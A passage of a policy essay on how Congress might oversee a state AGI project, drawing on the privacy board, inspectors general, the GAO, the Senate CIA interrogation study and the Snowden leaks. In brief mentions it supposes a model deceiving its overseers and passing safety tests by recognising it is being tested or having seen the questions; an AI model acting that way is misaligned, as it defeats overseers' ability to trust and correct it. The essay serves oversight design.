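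That case raised the second question, whether the Constitution lets Congress protect such officials from removal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates businesses and takes them to court. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

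The Court did not define executive power in that decision, and it said that an agency exercising none of it might not fall under the rule. The privacy board has a reasonable claim to be such an agency, since it cannot order anyone to stop anything. But on the first question, the appeals court refused to infer protection for the board's members precisely because they lack such power and only analyze and advise. The members would probably have a stronger case if Congress had written the protection into the statute, although the Supreme Court might still reject it.

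The appeal still appeared to be open in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the fired members. Even a victory would not restore the quorum. Felten's term expired in January 2025, and the extra year he could have served ended in January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but his return would give the board only two of the three members it needs.

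### A report from a board with one member

In April 2026, weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, the board's staff published a new report on it. The staff concluded that the program still provided significant intelligence and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also worried that FBI employees had become too hesitant to search the collected messages for information about Americans and might miss threats.

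The FBI searched for Americans more than 57,000 times in 2023, 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 times in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the drop after 2023 left threats unnoticed or mostly eliminated searches that should never have happened. The FBI had previously admitted to improper searches, including searches for people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests.

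Critics objected mainly to who had produced the report. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called it the work of one member hostile to civil liberties concerns. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report", after that member, Beth Williams. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, pointed out that Williams had worked in Trump's first administration and told people not to fall for the report.

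The board replied that its professional staff had written the report under rules that a full quorum adopted in October 2024, before the firings. Williams had already argued in 2025 that the board's work should continue, as it had when two Democrats were its only members and the staff issued recommendations on the CIA. Since the firings, another staff report has found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and did little to determine where the bureau spent its resources, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*.

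The defense is fair about the procedure, and the 2014 board had also considered Section 702 valuable. But in 2026 the board had no opposing members to challenge the report. When the board reviewed the program in 2023, its three Democrats wanted a court to approve searches for information about Americans. Williams and another Republican disagreed and published a long separate statement. Congress could compare the two arguments, and it renewed the program in 2024 without a warrant requirement. In 2026, Congress heard from only one side of the old board. Williams had also published an op-ed urging Congress to renew the law, which made it harder to see the staff's conclusion as independent.

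### Designing a board for an AGI project

Congress could use the privacy board as a starting point for a watchdog over a state AGI project. The new board would need a wider remit, covering both the model's safety and how officials use it. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would deal only with safety. The privacy board's lawyers would be better at recognizing abuse by officials than a dangerous fault in a model.

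The new board would therefore need its own engineers. Felten is a computer scientist, but the law requires members to have expertise in privacy and civil liberties, not software. The privacy board can hire staff outside the usual civil service rules, but the government caps their pay at less than $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI companies offer. It can also borrow employees from other agencies, but it would be risky for an AGI watchdog to borrow engineers from the project, since they would expect to return to the managers they had been checking.

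Those engineers would have to test the models. For the phone program, the board could learn a great deal from court orders and case files, but an AI project's files would mainly contain the tests its own staff had chosen to run. The existing law entitles the board to records and "other relevant material", which may or may not include a working model. A new law should let inspectors run every model, including unfinished ones, and examine its internals, using the project's computers. It should also let them see the logs of computing use, so that they would know to ask about any large training run with no corresponding model on the project's list.

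*Slaughter* makes it harder for Congress to give a board both real power and protection from being fired. If Congress gave a board a veto over training runs, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, courts would probably rule that its members exercised executive power and that the president could fire them at will. A board that only investigated and reported would have a better chance of keeping its protection, provided Congress wrote that protection clearly into law. Congress could also put the watchdog in the legislative branch, alongside its own auditor, the GAO, but a body there could not give orders to an executive agency.

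The quorum rule offers a partial way around this problem. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists quorum and supermajority requirements among the tools Congress still has. The effect of such a rule depends on what stops when members are missing. When the privacy board lacks a quorum, its reports stop but the surveillance continues, so an administration that dislikes oversight gains from leaving seats empty. For an AGI project, Congress could forbid spending on any large new training run unless a board with a quorum had reported on the project in the previous six months, so that a president who fired the members would delay the project.

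This would not stop a president from replacing board members with loyalists. Limiting how many members can come from one party would help, especially if reports needed four votes out of five, because at least one person from outside the largest party would have to agree. But the president's opponents in the Senate could halt the project by refusing to confirm anyone, perhaps while a foreign rival was catching up. To reduce that risk, the Senate could confirm alternates in advance. Inspections already under way should continue during a vacancy, with the remaining members publishing under their own names rather than the board's.

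Finally, an AGI board would need the right to publish. The privacy board has a duty to publish what it can, but the agencies it examines help decide what stays classified. If an AGI board found that a model had deceived its overseers, the project could use the same power to keep the finding secret. Congress could give officials 30 days to justify each deletion from a report and have someone outside the project settle disputes. It could also guarantee the board the right to publish a short statement, without the project's approval, saying whether it had found a serious problem and whether it had received the access it requested. A rival would gain very little from learning that the project had refused to let inspectors test a model.

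## Inspectors general, the GAO and the Senate's study of CIA interrogation

A state AGI project would have some auditors from its first day, though Congress could take years to create and staff a new board. Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, and the GAO audits agencies for Congress. The congressional intelligence committees can also investigate secret programs. The best-documented example is the Senate committee's study of how the CIA detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after September 11. The committee's staff read millions of pages of CIA records, and the committee then argued with the CIA for two years before the public could read any of the results.

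### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of them. The president nominates those at the largest agencies, and the Senate confirms them. The president can remove them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons. Inspectors general hire their own staff, have direct access to agency records and can issue subpoenas. If one reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the agency's head must pass the report to Congress unaltered within seven days.

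Most agency heads cannot stop an inspector general's inquiry, but the law makes exceptions for national security. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* lets the defense secretary forbid an audit that needs information about intelligence, sensitive operational plans or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress, and the secretary has another 30 to explain. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* lets the CIA's director stop an inquiry to protect "vital national security interests", but the director must give reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days. The U.S. Code (2021) gives the director of national intelligence the same power over the intelligence community's inspector general.

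The GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) lists six agency heads with such powers besides the CIA's director. They run the Defense, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments, the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve. The Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, was not on the list. A president who wanted to make an AGI project hard to audit would therefore have a reason to put it in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency.

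The choice of agency would also affect what the public learned. Most inspectors general must post their audits online within three days of completing them. The inspectors general for the CIA and the intelligence community have no explicit duty to publish anything, and the CIA inspector general's twice-yearly reports are classified. The CIA inspector general must certify in those reports that the office had full access to information, so the intelligence committees should at least learn if it did not.

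### The GAO's access and its limits

The GAO belongs to the legislative branch. Federal law entitles it to agency records, and it can sue an agency that withholds them, unless the records concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In a 2011 directive, the director of national intelligence told agencies to cooperate with the GAO generally, but usually to withhold information it wanted for reviews of "core" intelligence work, including collection, analysis and funding. Congress's intelligence committees oversee that work themselves.

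The GAO can audit more freely outside the intelligence agencies. In 2018 it published an audit of the cybersecurity of American weapons, based partly on classified test reports. The auditors found that between 2012 and 2017, military testers had discovered serious vulnerabilities in nearly every weapon system under development that they tested. In one case, two testers needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. In another, testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Program officials still believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic.

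The public report did not name the weapons or describe their flaws in detail, so an enemy would have learned little it could use. Congress and the public still learned that the problem was widespread and that managers were too confident. The GAO could report on an AGI project in much the same way, stating how many models had failed a safety test and whether anyone had fixed them. For the weapons report, however, the GAO's auditors relied on the military's own test teams, who had been willing to record embarrassing results, rather than breaking into the weapons themselves.

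### The CIA inspector general's review

After September 11, the CIA held suspects in secret prisons abroad. It used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", including keeping prisoners awake for days and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face to make them feel they are drowning. In November 2002 a prisoner, Gul Rahman, died at a CIA site in Afghanistan. Two months later John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, began a review of the program. His staff conducted more than 100 interviews and read about 38,000 pages of documents.

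The review, finished in May 2004, found that interrogators had waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks, 183 times. Their waterboarding method differed from the one Justice Department lawyers had approved. An officer had threatened another prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. The CIA's director, George Tenet, suspended the enhanced techniques in June, but senior officials approved using most of them on another prisoner in July.

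Helgerson's office had excellent access but repeated some of the agency's mistakes. The review credited Mohammed with information that led to the arrest of Saleh al-Marri, an al-Qaeda operative in the United States. But the FBI had arrested al-Marri in December 2001, more than a year before the CIA captured Mohammed. CIA officers had supplied the claim, and the inspector general's staff had not checked it against the dates.

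The public waited years for the review, which the CIA released in heavily redacted form in 2008 and more fully in August 2009, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued under FOIA. Meanwhile, another CIA director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office. Helgerson agreed to several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints from the officers his office investigated.

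### Six million pages on the CIA's computers

Until September 2006, the CIA told only the Senate intelligence committee's chair and vice chair about the interrogation program. By then, 117 of its 119 known prisoners had entered custody. In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that CIA officers had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. CIA director Michael Hayden offered the committee written records of the same sessions, which described much harsher treatment than the CIA had led senators to expect. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole program.

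The CIA would not send its records to the Senate, so the committee's staff read them in a building the CIA leased in Virginia, on computers the agency supplied. CIA contractors reviewed every document before releasing it. The committee had its own section of the network, and the two sides agreed that no CIA employees except technicians would access it.

The CIA eventually handed over more than six million pages, at first with no index. It withheld about 9,400 other documents while the White House considered whether to claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential. The White House never formally claimed it, but the committee still did not get the documents. In 2010 CIA staff removed about 920 documents they had already provided. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, later told the Senate that the CIA had first denied this, then blamed its contractors,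 and then said the White House had ordered it. The White House denied giving the order.

In August 2009 the Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry into some of the interrogations, and the CIA would not make its officers give interviews while they might face charges. The committee's Republicans then withdrew from the study. The study's staff continued, using records of interviews that the CIA's inspector general had already conducted. In December 2012 the committee voted 9 to 6 to approve a report of more than 6,000 pages.

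### The CIA searches the committee's files

The documents on the network included parts of an internal CIA study prepared for Leon Panetta, the agency's director when the Senate inquiry began. Feinstein said the study's conclusions matched some of the findings that the CIA was officially disputing. Committee staff took a partly blacked-out copy to a safe in the Senate without the CIA review that the agency's rules required. Feinstein defended the staff by pointing out that the CIA had already destroyed videotapes and removed documents.

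In January 2014, CIA employees searched the committee's section of the network to find out how its staff had obtained the study. The agency's acting general counsel also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime. He had been a lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogation program, and according to Feinstein, the committee's report mentioned him more than 1,600 times.

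CIA director John Brennan at first denied that the agency had hacked into Senate computers. In July 2014 the CIA's own inspector general, by then David Buckley, found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to do so. Buckley also found that the accusation against the Senate staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized. A review board he appointed later recommended no punishment, partly because the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed on the rules for the network. The Justice Department did not charge anyone.

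Auditors of an AGI project would probably also have to work on the project's computers, because the model weights could not leave the building. If the project's managers could see the auditors' searches, they would learn which models and employees were under suspicion. Auditors would need a part of the system whose access logs they controlled, and written rules about who could enter it.

### The fight over redactions

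In April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to send the report's summary and conclusions to President Obama for declassification. The White House gave the CIA the lead in deciding what to remove. In August the committee received a version with about 15 percent of the text blacked out. Feinstein refused to publish it, arguing that the redactions hid facts that supported the findings.

Much of the argument was about pseudonyms. The committee had used them in place of CIA officers' names so that readers could tell when the same person had made several important decisions. The CIA wanted to remove the pseudonyms too, because there was a real risk that a series of postings and actions could reveal who an officer was. But without them, nobody outside could see whether the CIA had promoted someone after a serious mistake. The committee gave way on almost all of the pseudonyms, and about 7 percent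 of the final text was blacked out.

Delay favored the CIA because Republicans had won the Senate in November 2014 and would take over the committee in January, when Feinstein would lose the power to publish. Four days before publication, Secretary of State John Kerry called her to raise concerns that releasing the report then might endanger Americans abroad. Feinstein released about 500 pages on December 9.

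The full report, now more than 6,700 pages, stayed classified. The committee's new chair, Richard Burr, asked federal agencies to return their copies. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the report belonged to Congress, so FOIA did not cover it.

### The CIA's objections and the committee's reply

The summary found that the CIA had wrongly held at least 26 of the 119 prisoners. It concluded that the enhanced techniques had not been an effective way to get intelligence, and that the CIA had given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department, Congress and its own inspector general. The committee tested the CIA's 20 most prominent claims of success against the agency's own records. In some cases, the techniques had no connection to the success. In others, the information was already available from another source, or the prisoner had given it before interrogators used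 the techniques.

The CIA published the response it had given the committee in June 2013. It admitted that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had supervised them badly at first and had often failed to hold officers accountable. But it said that prisoners who had undergone the techniques had provided intelligence that helped to stop attacks, and it denied having set out to mislead anyone. It considered it impossible to know whether other methods could have obtained the same information. It also objected that the committee had reached its conclusions without interviewing the officers involved.

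The committee replied that the Justice Department's inquiry had made interviews impossible, and that it had used transcripts of the inspector general's interviews instead. After receiving the CIA's response, committee staff spent about 60 hours going over the disagreements with CIA officials, corrected some errors and added detailed rebuttals in the footnotes. The committee also noted that the CIA had told policymakers for years that the techniques produced information unavailable by other means. That claim is hard to reconcile with the CIA's position that it is unknowable whether other methods would have produced the same information.

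The committee has the stronger argument on the 20 cases, because dated cables show what the CIA knew and when. The lack of interviews matters more in judging whether officials lied or merely repeated bad information. The Justice Department closed its inquiry in August 2012, so the committee could have tried to interview people before it voted in December, or in the two years between the vote and publication.

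### Who decides what the public reads

Both groups of cleared auditors learned a great deal about a program that the CIA had hidden from most of Congress. However, the CIA controlled the documents, the computers and the first draft of the redactions. It could therefore shorten the published account, or delay it until control of the committee changed, without winning the argument over the facts.

The Senate could have gotten around this under a 1976 resolution, which lets the intelligence committee vote to disclose classified information and lets the full Senate decide if the president objects. The committee chose to negotiate instead. Voting against the CIA's advice would have been politically risky, since opponents could have blamed the senators for any attack that followed. A senator can also read secrets aloud on the Senate floor without being prosecuted, because the Constitution protects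 what members of Congress say there. Mark Udall, who had just lost his seat, described the findings of the study for Panetta in a floor speech the day after publication.

Neither route would be easy to use against an AGI project, because its leaders could say that any disclosure would help China. To make publication depend less on one senator's courage, Congress could require the project to release an unclassified summary of each audit by a fixed date.

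An inquiry timed like the Senate study would also come too late for an AGI project. President Obama had ended the interrogation program in January 2009, before the main inquiry began, so the report could only explain what had gone wrong. Helgerson's narrower review took about 16 months and led to a suspension while the program was still running.

### Auditors under pressure

In January 2025 President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge found in September that the removals were improper, but did not reinstate anyone while the case continued, because Trump could give notice and remove them again. Congressional Research Service analysts think it is unclear how *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 ruling on the president's power to fire officials, affects Congress's options for protecting inspectors general.

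They also report that many of the posts have stayed vacant and that some offices now have political appointees in management. An early analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, found that some inspectors general published far fewer reports than usual in the six months to March 2026. In the fall of 2025, the White House budget office withheld money from the inspectors general's joint council for more than a month. The council's website and several sites for reporting fraud went offline, so officials had cut off public access to the inspectors general's reports without classifying any of them.

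The GAO should be harder for a president to control. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specific causes. When the post is vacant, a bipartisan commission from both houses of Congress recommends candidates to the president, according to the GAO's *Office of the Comptroller General*. The president then nominates someone, and the Senate must consent.

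The last comptroller general's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, a longtime GAO official, has led the GAO since then (INTOSAI Journal, *Orice Williams Brown*). On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to the post. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) explains that the GAO had repeatedly found that the administration broke the law by withholding money Congress had approved. The budget office disputed those findings. The comptroller general can sue over such violations, and a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that nobody else may be able to.

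A Senate committee aide said Ueland's nomination had bypassed the bipartisan selection process (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*). At a hearing three days after the nomination, Ueland promised to oversee the administration he had served and told senators, "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *'I'm not here as a plant,'*). The committee advanced the nomination by December 1. Republican Senator Thom Tillis kept it out of a planned vote on a large group of nominees, so Ueland would need a separate vote (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*). Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

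If the Senate confirms Ueland, he could serve until 2041. The long term is meant to help a comptroller general act independently, and Ueland may do so. But it would also make it very hard to replace one who was reluctant to examine a president's AGI project.

### Could they audit AI training?

By law, inspectors general must have demonstrated ability in accounting, auditing, financial analysis, law, management, public administration or investigations. The CIA's inspector general also needs experience in foreign intelligence. Technical knowledge is not required, though inspectors general can hire people who have it. The GAO is better equipped, with a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing government AI systems, which covers governance, data, performance and monitoring.

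Inspectors general and the GAO could usefully audit an AGI project without understanding every detail of the model. They could examine the project's spending on computing, check whether staff had completed the required safety tests, and find out whether a manager had overruled an engineer who wanted to stop. Investigators are good at this work, and without it a project could hide serious misconduct.

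They would struggle to judge whether the tests were good. A model might pass a test because it was safe, because it had seen the questions during training or because it recognized that it was being tested. Telling these apart takes specialists who can run their own experiments, so Hastings-Woodhouse is probably right to want a specialized audit team as well. In the 2018 weapons audit, the GAO could rely on testers who had tried to break into the systems. An AGI project would need similar testers who did not report to its director.

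Generalist overseers have long struggled to judge technical decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, recalls Justice John Paul Stevens admitting during discussions of a highly technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo argues that government needs expertise to handle complicated technology, but that this expertise makes its decisions harder for courts, Congress and the public to check. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, versions, test results and monitoring. Overseers could then use AI to search the records and question the assumptions behind a decision.

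Caputo is writing about agencies that use AI in ordinary administration, but the dossier would suit an AGI project if the law required staff to keep it up to date during training. AI could also speed up large investigations. Senate staff took years to work through six million pages, and a current model could help search that many in days. The auditors would need a model from another developer, running on secure computers that the project did not control, because the project's own model might be what they were investigating.

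## The Snowden disclosures: leaks, the press and the Espionage Act

Unlike the inspectors general, Senate staff and privacy board members who examined secret programs, Edward Snowden acted without the government's permission. In 2012 and 2013, while working for contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, he copied a huge number of classified documents, which he then gave to journalists. The publication of one of them, a court order, did more to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records than seven years of official supervision.

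### Who already knew

The NSA began collecting the records in October 2001 on President Bush's authority alone. From May 2006 it collected them under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges met in secret and normally heard only the government's side. The judges renewed the program about every 90 days.

In early 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been automatically checking new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of reasonable suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA had "so frequently and systemically violated" the privacy rules that they had never worked. For about six months the NSA needed the court's approval for each search. But Walton was enforcing the program's rules, and nobody appeared before him to argue that the program itself was illegal.

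Some members of Congress also knew about the program, and others could have learned of it. The intelligence committees received briefings, and before votes in 2010 and 2011 to renew Section 215, the law behind the program, officials prepared a classified summary that other members could read in a secure room. But in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass on the letter offering the summary, so many House members voted without knowing it existed. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act but could not disclose it, told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out.

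On March 12, 2013, at a public hearing, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent Clapper the question a day earlier, and Wyden's staff invited him to correct the answer afterward, but he did not. Other senators on the committee had been briefed on the program, but correcting Clapper in public would have meant disclosing it. After the leak, Clapper first called his answer the "least untruthful" one he could give, and later said he had been thinking of a different program. The Justice Department never charged him.

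### From the leaked order to the USA Freedom Act

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Wake-Up Call* (2015) recounts that in June 2013 the *Guardian* published an order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over, every day for three months, records of all its customers' calls.

*USA Today* had described much the same program in May 2006, citing anonymous sources. Phone companies disputed parts of that story, the government would not confirm it, and the collection continued. In 2013 officials could not dismiss the *Guardian*'s report, because the paper had published an order signed by a judge.

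In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was intercepting their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so it could point to the leaked order as evidence that the surveillance covered its own calls. It sued on June 11, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

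The May 2015 ruling against the program, in the ACLU's suit, was unanimous. The three appeals judges called the government's idea of what was "relevant" to an investigation "unprecedented and unwarranted" (The Intercept, 2015). In a passage the ACLU quoted, they warned that the same reasoning would let the government collect everyone's financial and medical records in bulk. But they did not decide whether the program was constitutional, and they left a lower court to consider ordering the NSA to stop (Justia, *ACLU v. Clapper*, 2015).

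With Section 215 about to expire, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which President Obama signed on June 2, 2015. The act left the records with the phone companies and let the government obtain them only with the surveillance court's approval. It also dealt with the secrecy that had let the program last so long. The government must review the court's important opinions for declassification and publish as much of them as it can, and the court must keep a list of outside lawyers with security clearances who can argue for privacy in significant cases. A state AGI project would need similar rules if its lawyers were interpreting the law in secret.

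The NSA gave up even the narrower system in 2019, after phone companies had repeatedly sent it records it had no right to receive. Congress let the legal authority lapse the next year.

### The government's account of the damage

The phone program was only a small part of what Snowden took. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee put the total at about 1.5 million documents and said most had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Many described military and intelligence programs that foreign governments would like to know about. Clapper called Snowden's actions the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. He said terrorists had changed how they communicated, and later said the leaks had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years.

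Outsiders cannot properly check claims about the harm done by Snowden's leaks, because the detailed damage assessments are still mostly classified. The number of documents he took is a poor measure of harm, since journalists published only a small part of them. Any increase in encryption after the leaks also had benefits, because encryption protects ordinary people from criminals even though it helps terrorists hide from the NSA. Some of the disclosures are hard to defend as exposing abuse. For example, Snowden told a Hong Kong newspaper about American hacking of computers in China, which is the kind of work Congress funds the NSA to do. Other documents were more clearly useful to the public, such as those suggesting that the NSA had weakened a standard for generating random numbers.

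An employee who copied files from an AGI project as broadly as Snowden did might take the model weights, and could cause far more harm than he did. Physical limits on outgoing data would help prevent the theft of weights, but they would hardly slow down someone leaking a four-page memo about a failed safety test.

### What the Espionage Act punishes

The government charged Snowden in June 2013 with theft and two offenses under the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia ever since. Congress passed the act in 1917 with spies in mind, but its wording also covers people who talk to newspapers. Congressional Research Service analysts point out that no single statute bans every leak of classified information. In a typical leak case under the Espionage Act, prosecutors have to prove that:

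1. The information related to the national defense. Courts take this to mean that the government kept it closely held, and most also require that its release could harm the United States or help a foreign country.
2. The defendant gave it to someone who was not entitled to receive it.
3. The defendant acted willfully, which courts generally take to mean knowing that it was against the law.
4. If the defendant passed on information without handing over a document, they had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country.

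Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Classification is not strictly part of the test. Congress has never passed a law defining classified information, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (2019), so leaking it does not automatically break the act, although the marking helps prosecutors. The exception is communications intelligence, which a separate section protects if it is classified, and prosecutors do not have to show that its release could do harm.

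None of these elements concerns the defendant's motive or the information's value to the public, so judges usually keep both from the jury. No leaker has ever won an acquittal on the ground that the public needed to know, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*. The government has never prosecuted a traditional news organization for publishing a leak.

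For most of the act's history, the government rarely used it against people who talked to the press. Vladeck (2015), in *Prosecuting Leaks under U.S. Law*, counts three publicly known leak prosecutions before 2009. By early 2014 the Obama administration had charged seven officials. One likely reason for the increase is that computers now record who opened, printed or emailed a document.

The outcomes of leak prosecutions vary widely. Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, and a judge dismissed the case against him in 1973, largely because White House operatives had broken into his psychiatrist's office. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained through approved channels that the agency was wasting more than $1 billion on a surveillance system, and later talked to a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies for keeping documents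 and misleading investigators. In 2011 they dropped those charges and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but by then he had lost his career.

Later defendants received harsher punishments. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed a journalist one report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems, and in 2018 a judge sentenced her to 63 months in prison. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, leaked documents on drone strikes, including evidence that most of the people killed during one operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. He received a 45-month sentence in 2021.

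### Prosecutions and searches in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the Justice Department barred prosecutors, with narrow exceptions, from seizing reporters' records to find their sources. Attorney General Pam Bondi reversed that policy in spring 2025. Prosecutors can again use subpoenas and search warrants, though they normally have to try to get the information elsewhere first and get approval from senior officials.

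In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of a *Washington Post* reporter and took her electronic devices. The Justice Department later subpoenaed reporters at the *Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* to testify before a grand jury, then withdrew the subpoenas without explanation, as Richer and Tucker reported in *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony* (2026). Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that reporters "are not our targets" but that leak investigations would continue. Reporters have no federal shield law. The House unanimously passed one, the PRESS Act, but Senator Tom Cotton blocked it in December 2024, according to the media critic Dan Kennedy.

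The government has continued to prosecute sources. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, to 37 months for leaking documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran. In October 2026 prosecutors charged James Comey, the former FBI director, over a leak to *The New York Times* ten years earlier. His lawyers say someone else passed on the information and two earlier investigations ended without charges, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). Comey calls the case an abuse of the Justice Department. At a hearing on October 30, the judge pressed his lawyers on their attempt to have it dismissed, as Deese reported in *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid* (2026).

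The case of Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor, shows more about how a leaker gets caught. The FBI arrested him on October 23, 2026, and accused him of passing classified information to a journalist he was dating. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), investigators compared database logs, building records and phone records. No more than six people had opened the journalist's newsletter from the government facility, and Brinksman was the only one of them investigators identified as having opened all five classified reports and all five matching articles. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Espionage Act*, an advocacy newsletter, argues that the articles, which dealt with Israel's ties to American intelligence, were firmly in the public interest, but a jury would probably never hear that argument.

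### Lawful routes for people with clearances

An intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first get instructions for doing so securely.

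Complaints made through the inspector general sometimes reach Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence official complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, and Congress received the complaint about six weeks later. But the acting director of national intelligence had at first withheld it on the Justice Department's advice, and the committees knew to ask for it only because the inspector general told them it existed. Trump fired the inspector general the following April. Congress has since given the inspector general the authority to decide which complaints count as urgent.

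Intelligence workers have weaker protection from reprisals than most federal employees. Their complaints about reprisals go mainly to officials inside the government rather than to a court. Contractors like Snowden had very little protection when he was deciding what to do in 2013, and Congress extended the protections to them only in 2018. Snowden says he raised his concerns with colleagues and superiors. The NSA says it found only one email from him, which asked about legal authorities.

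The larger difficulty is that a complaint would have gone to an inspector general and committees that already knew about the phone program. These routes help much less when overseers have approved the practice than when they do not know about it.

The definition of an urgent concern would also cause problems at an AGI project, because it excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An engineer's report that managers had falsified a safety test would clearly qualify, but a warning that the project was training models faster than anyone could make them safe might not, even though it could be more important.

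Whistleblower protections at private AI companies have different gaps. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. California's AI law protects some staff, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell noted in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

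The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and extended it to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Grassley's own bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Either version would protect people from their employers but would not give them a defense to a charge under the Espionage Act.

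### What the AI warnings of autumn 2026 would have cost

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon's letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate backed the same bill.

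In October David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, published an essay in *The Atlantic* explaining why he had quit. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). That same week OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information, CBS News reported. They had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety group (Washenko, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, 2026).

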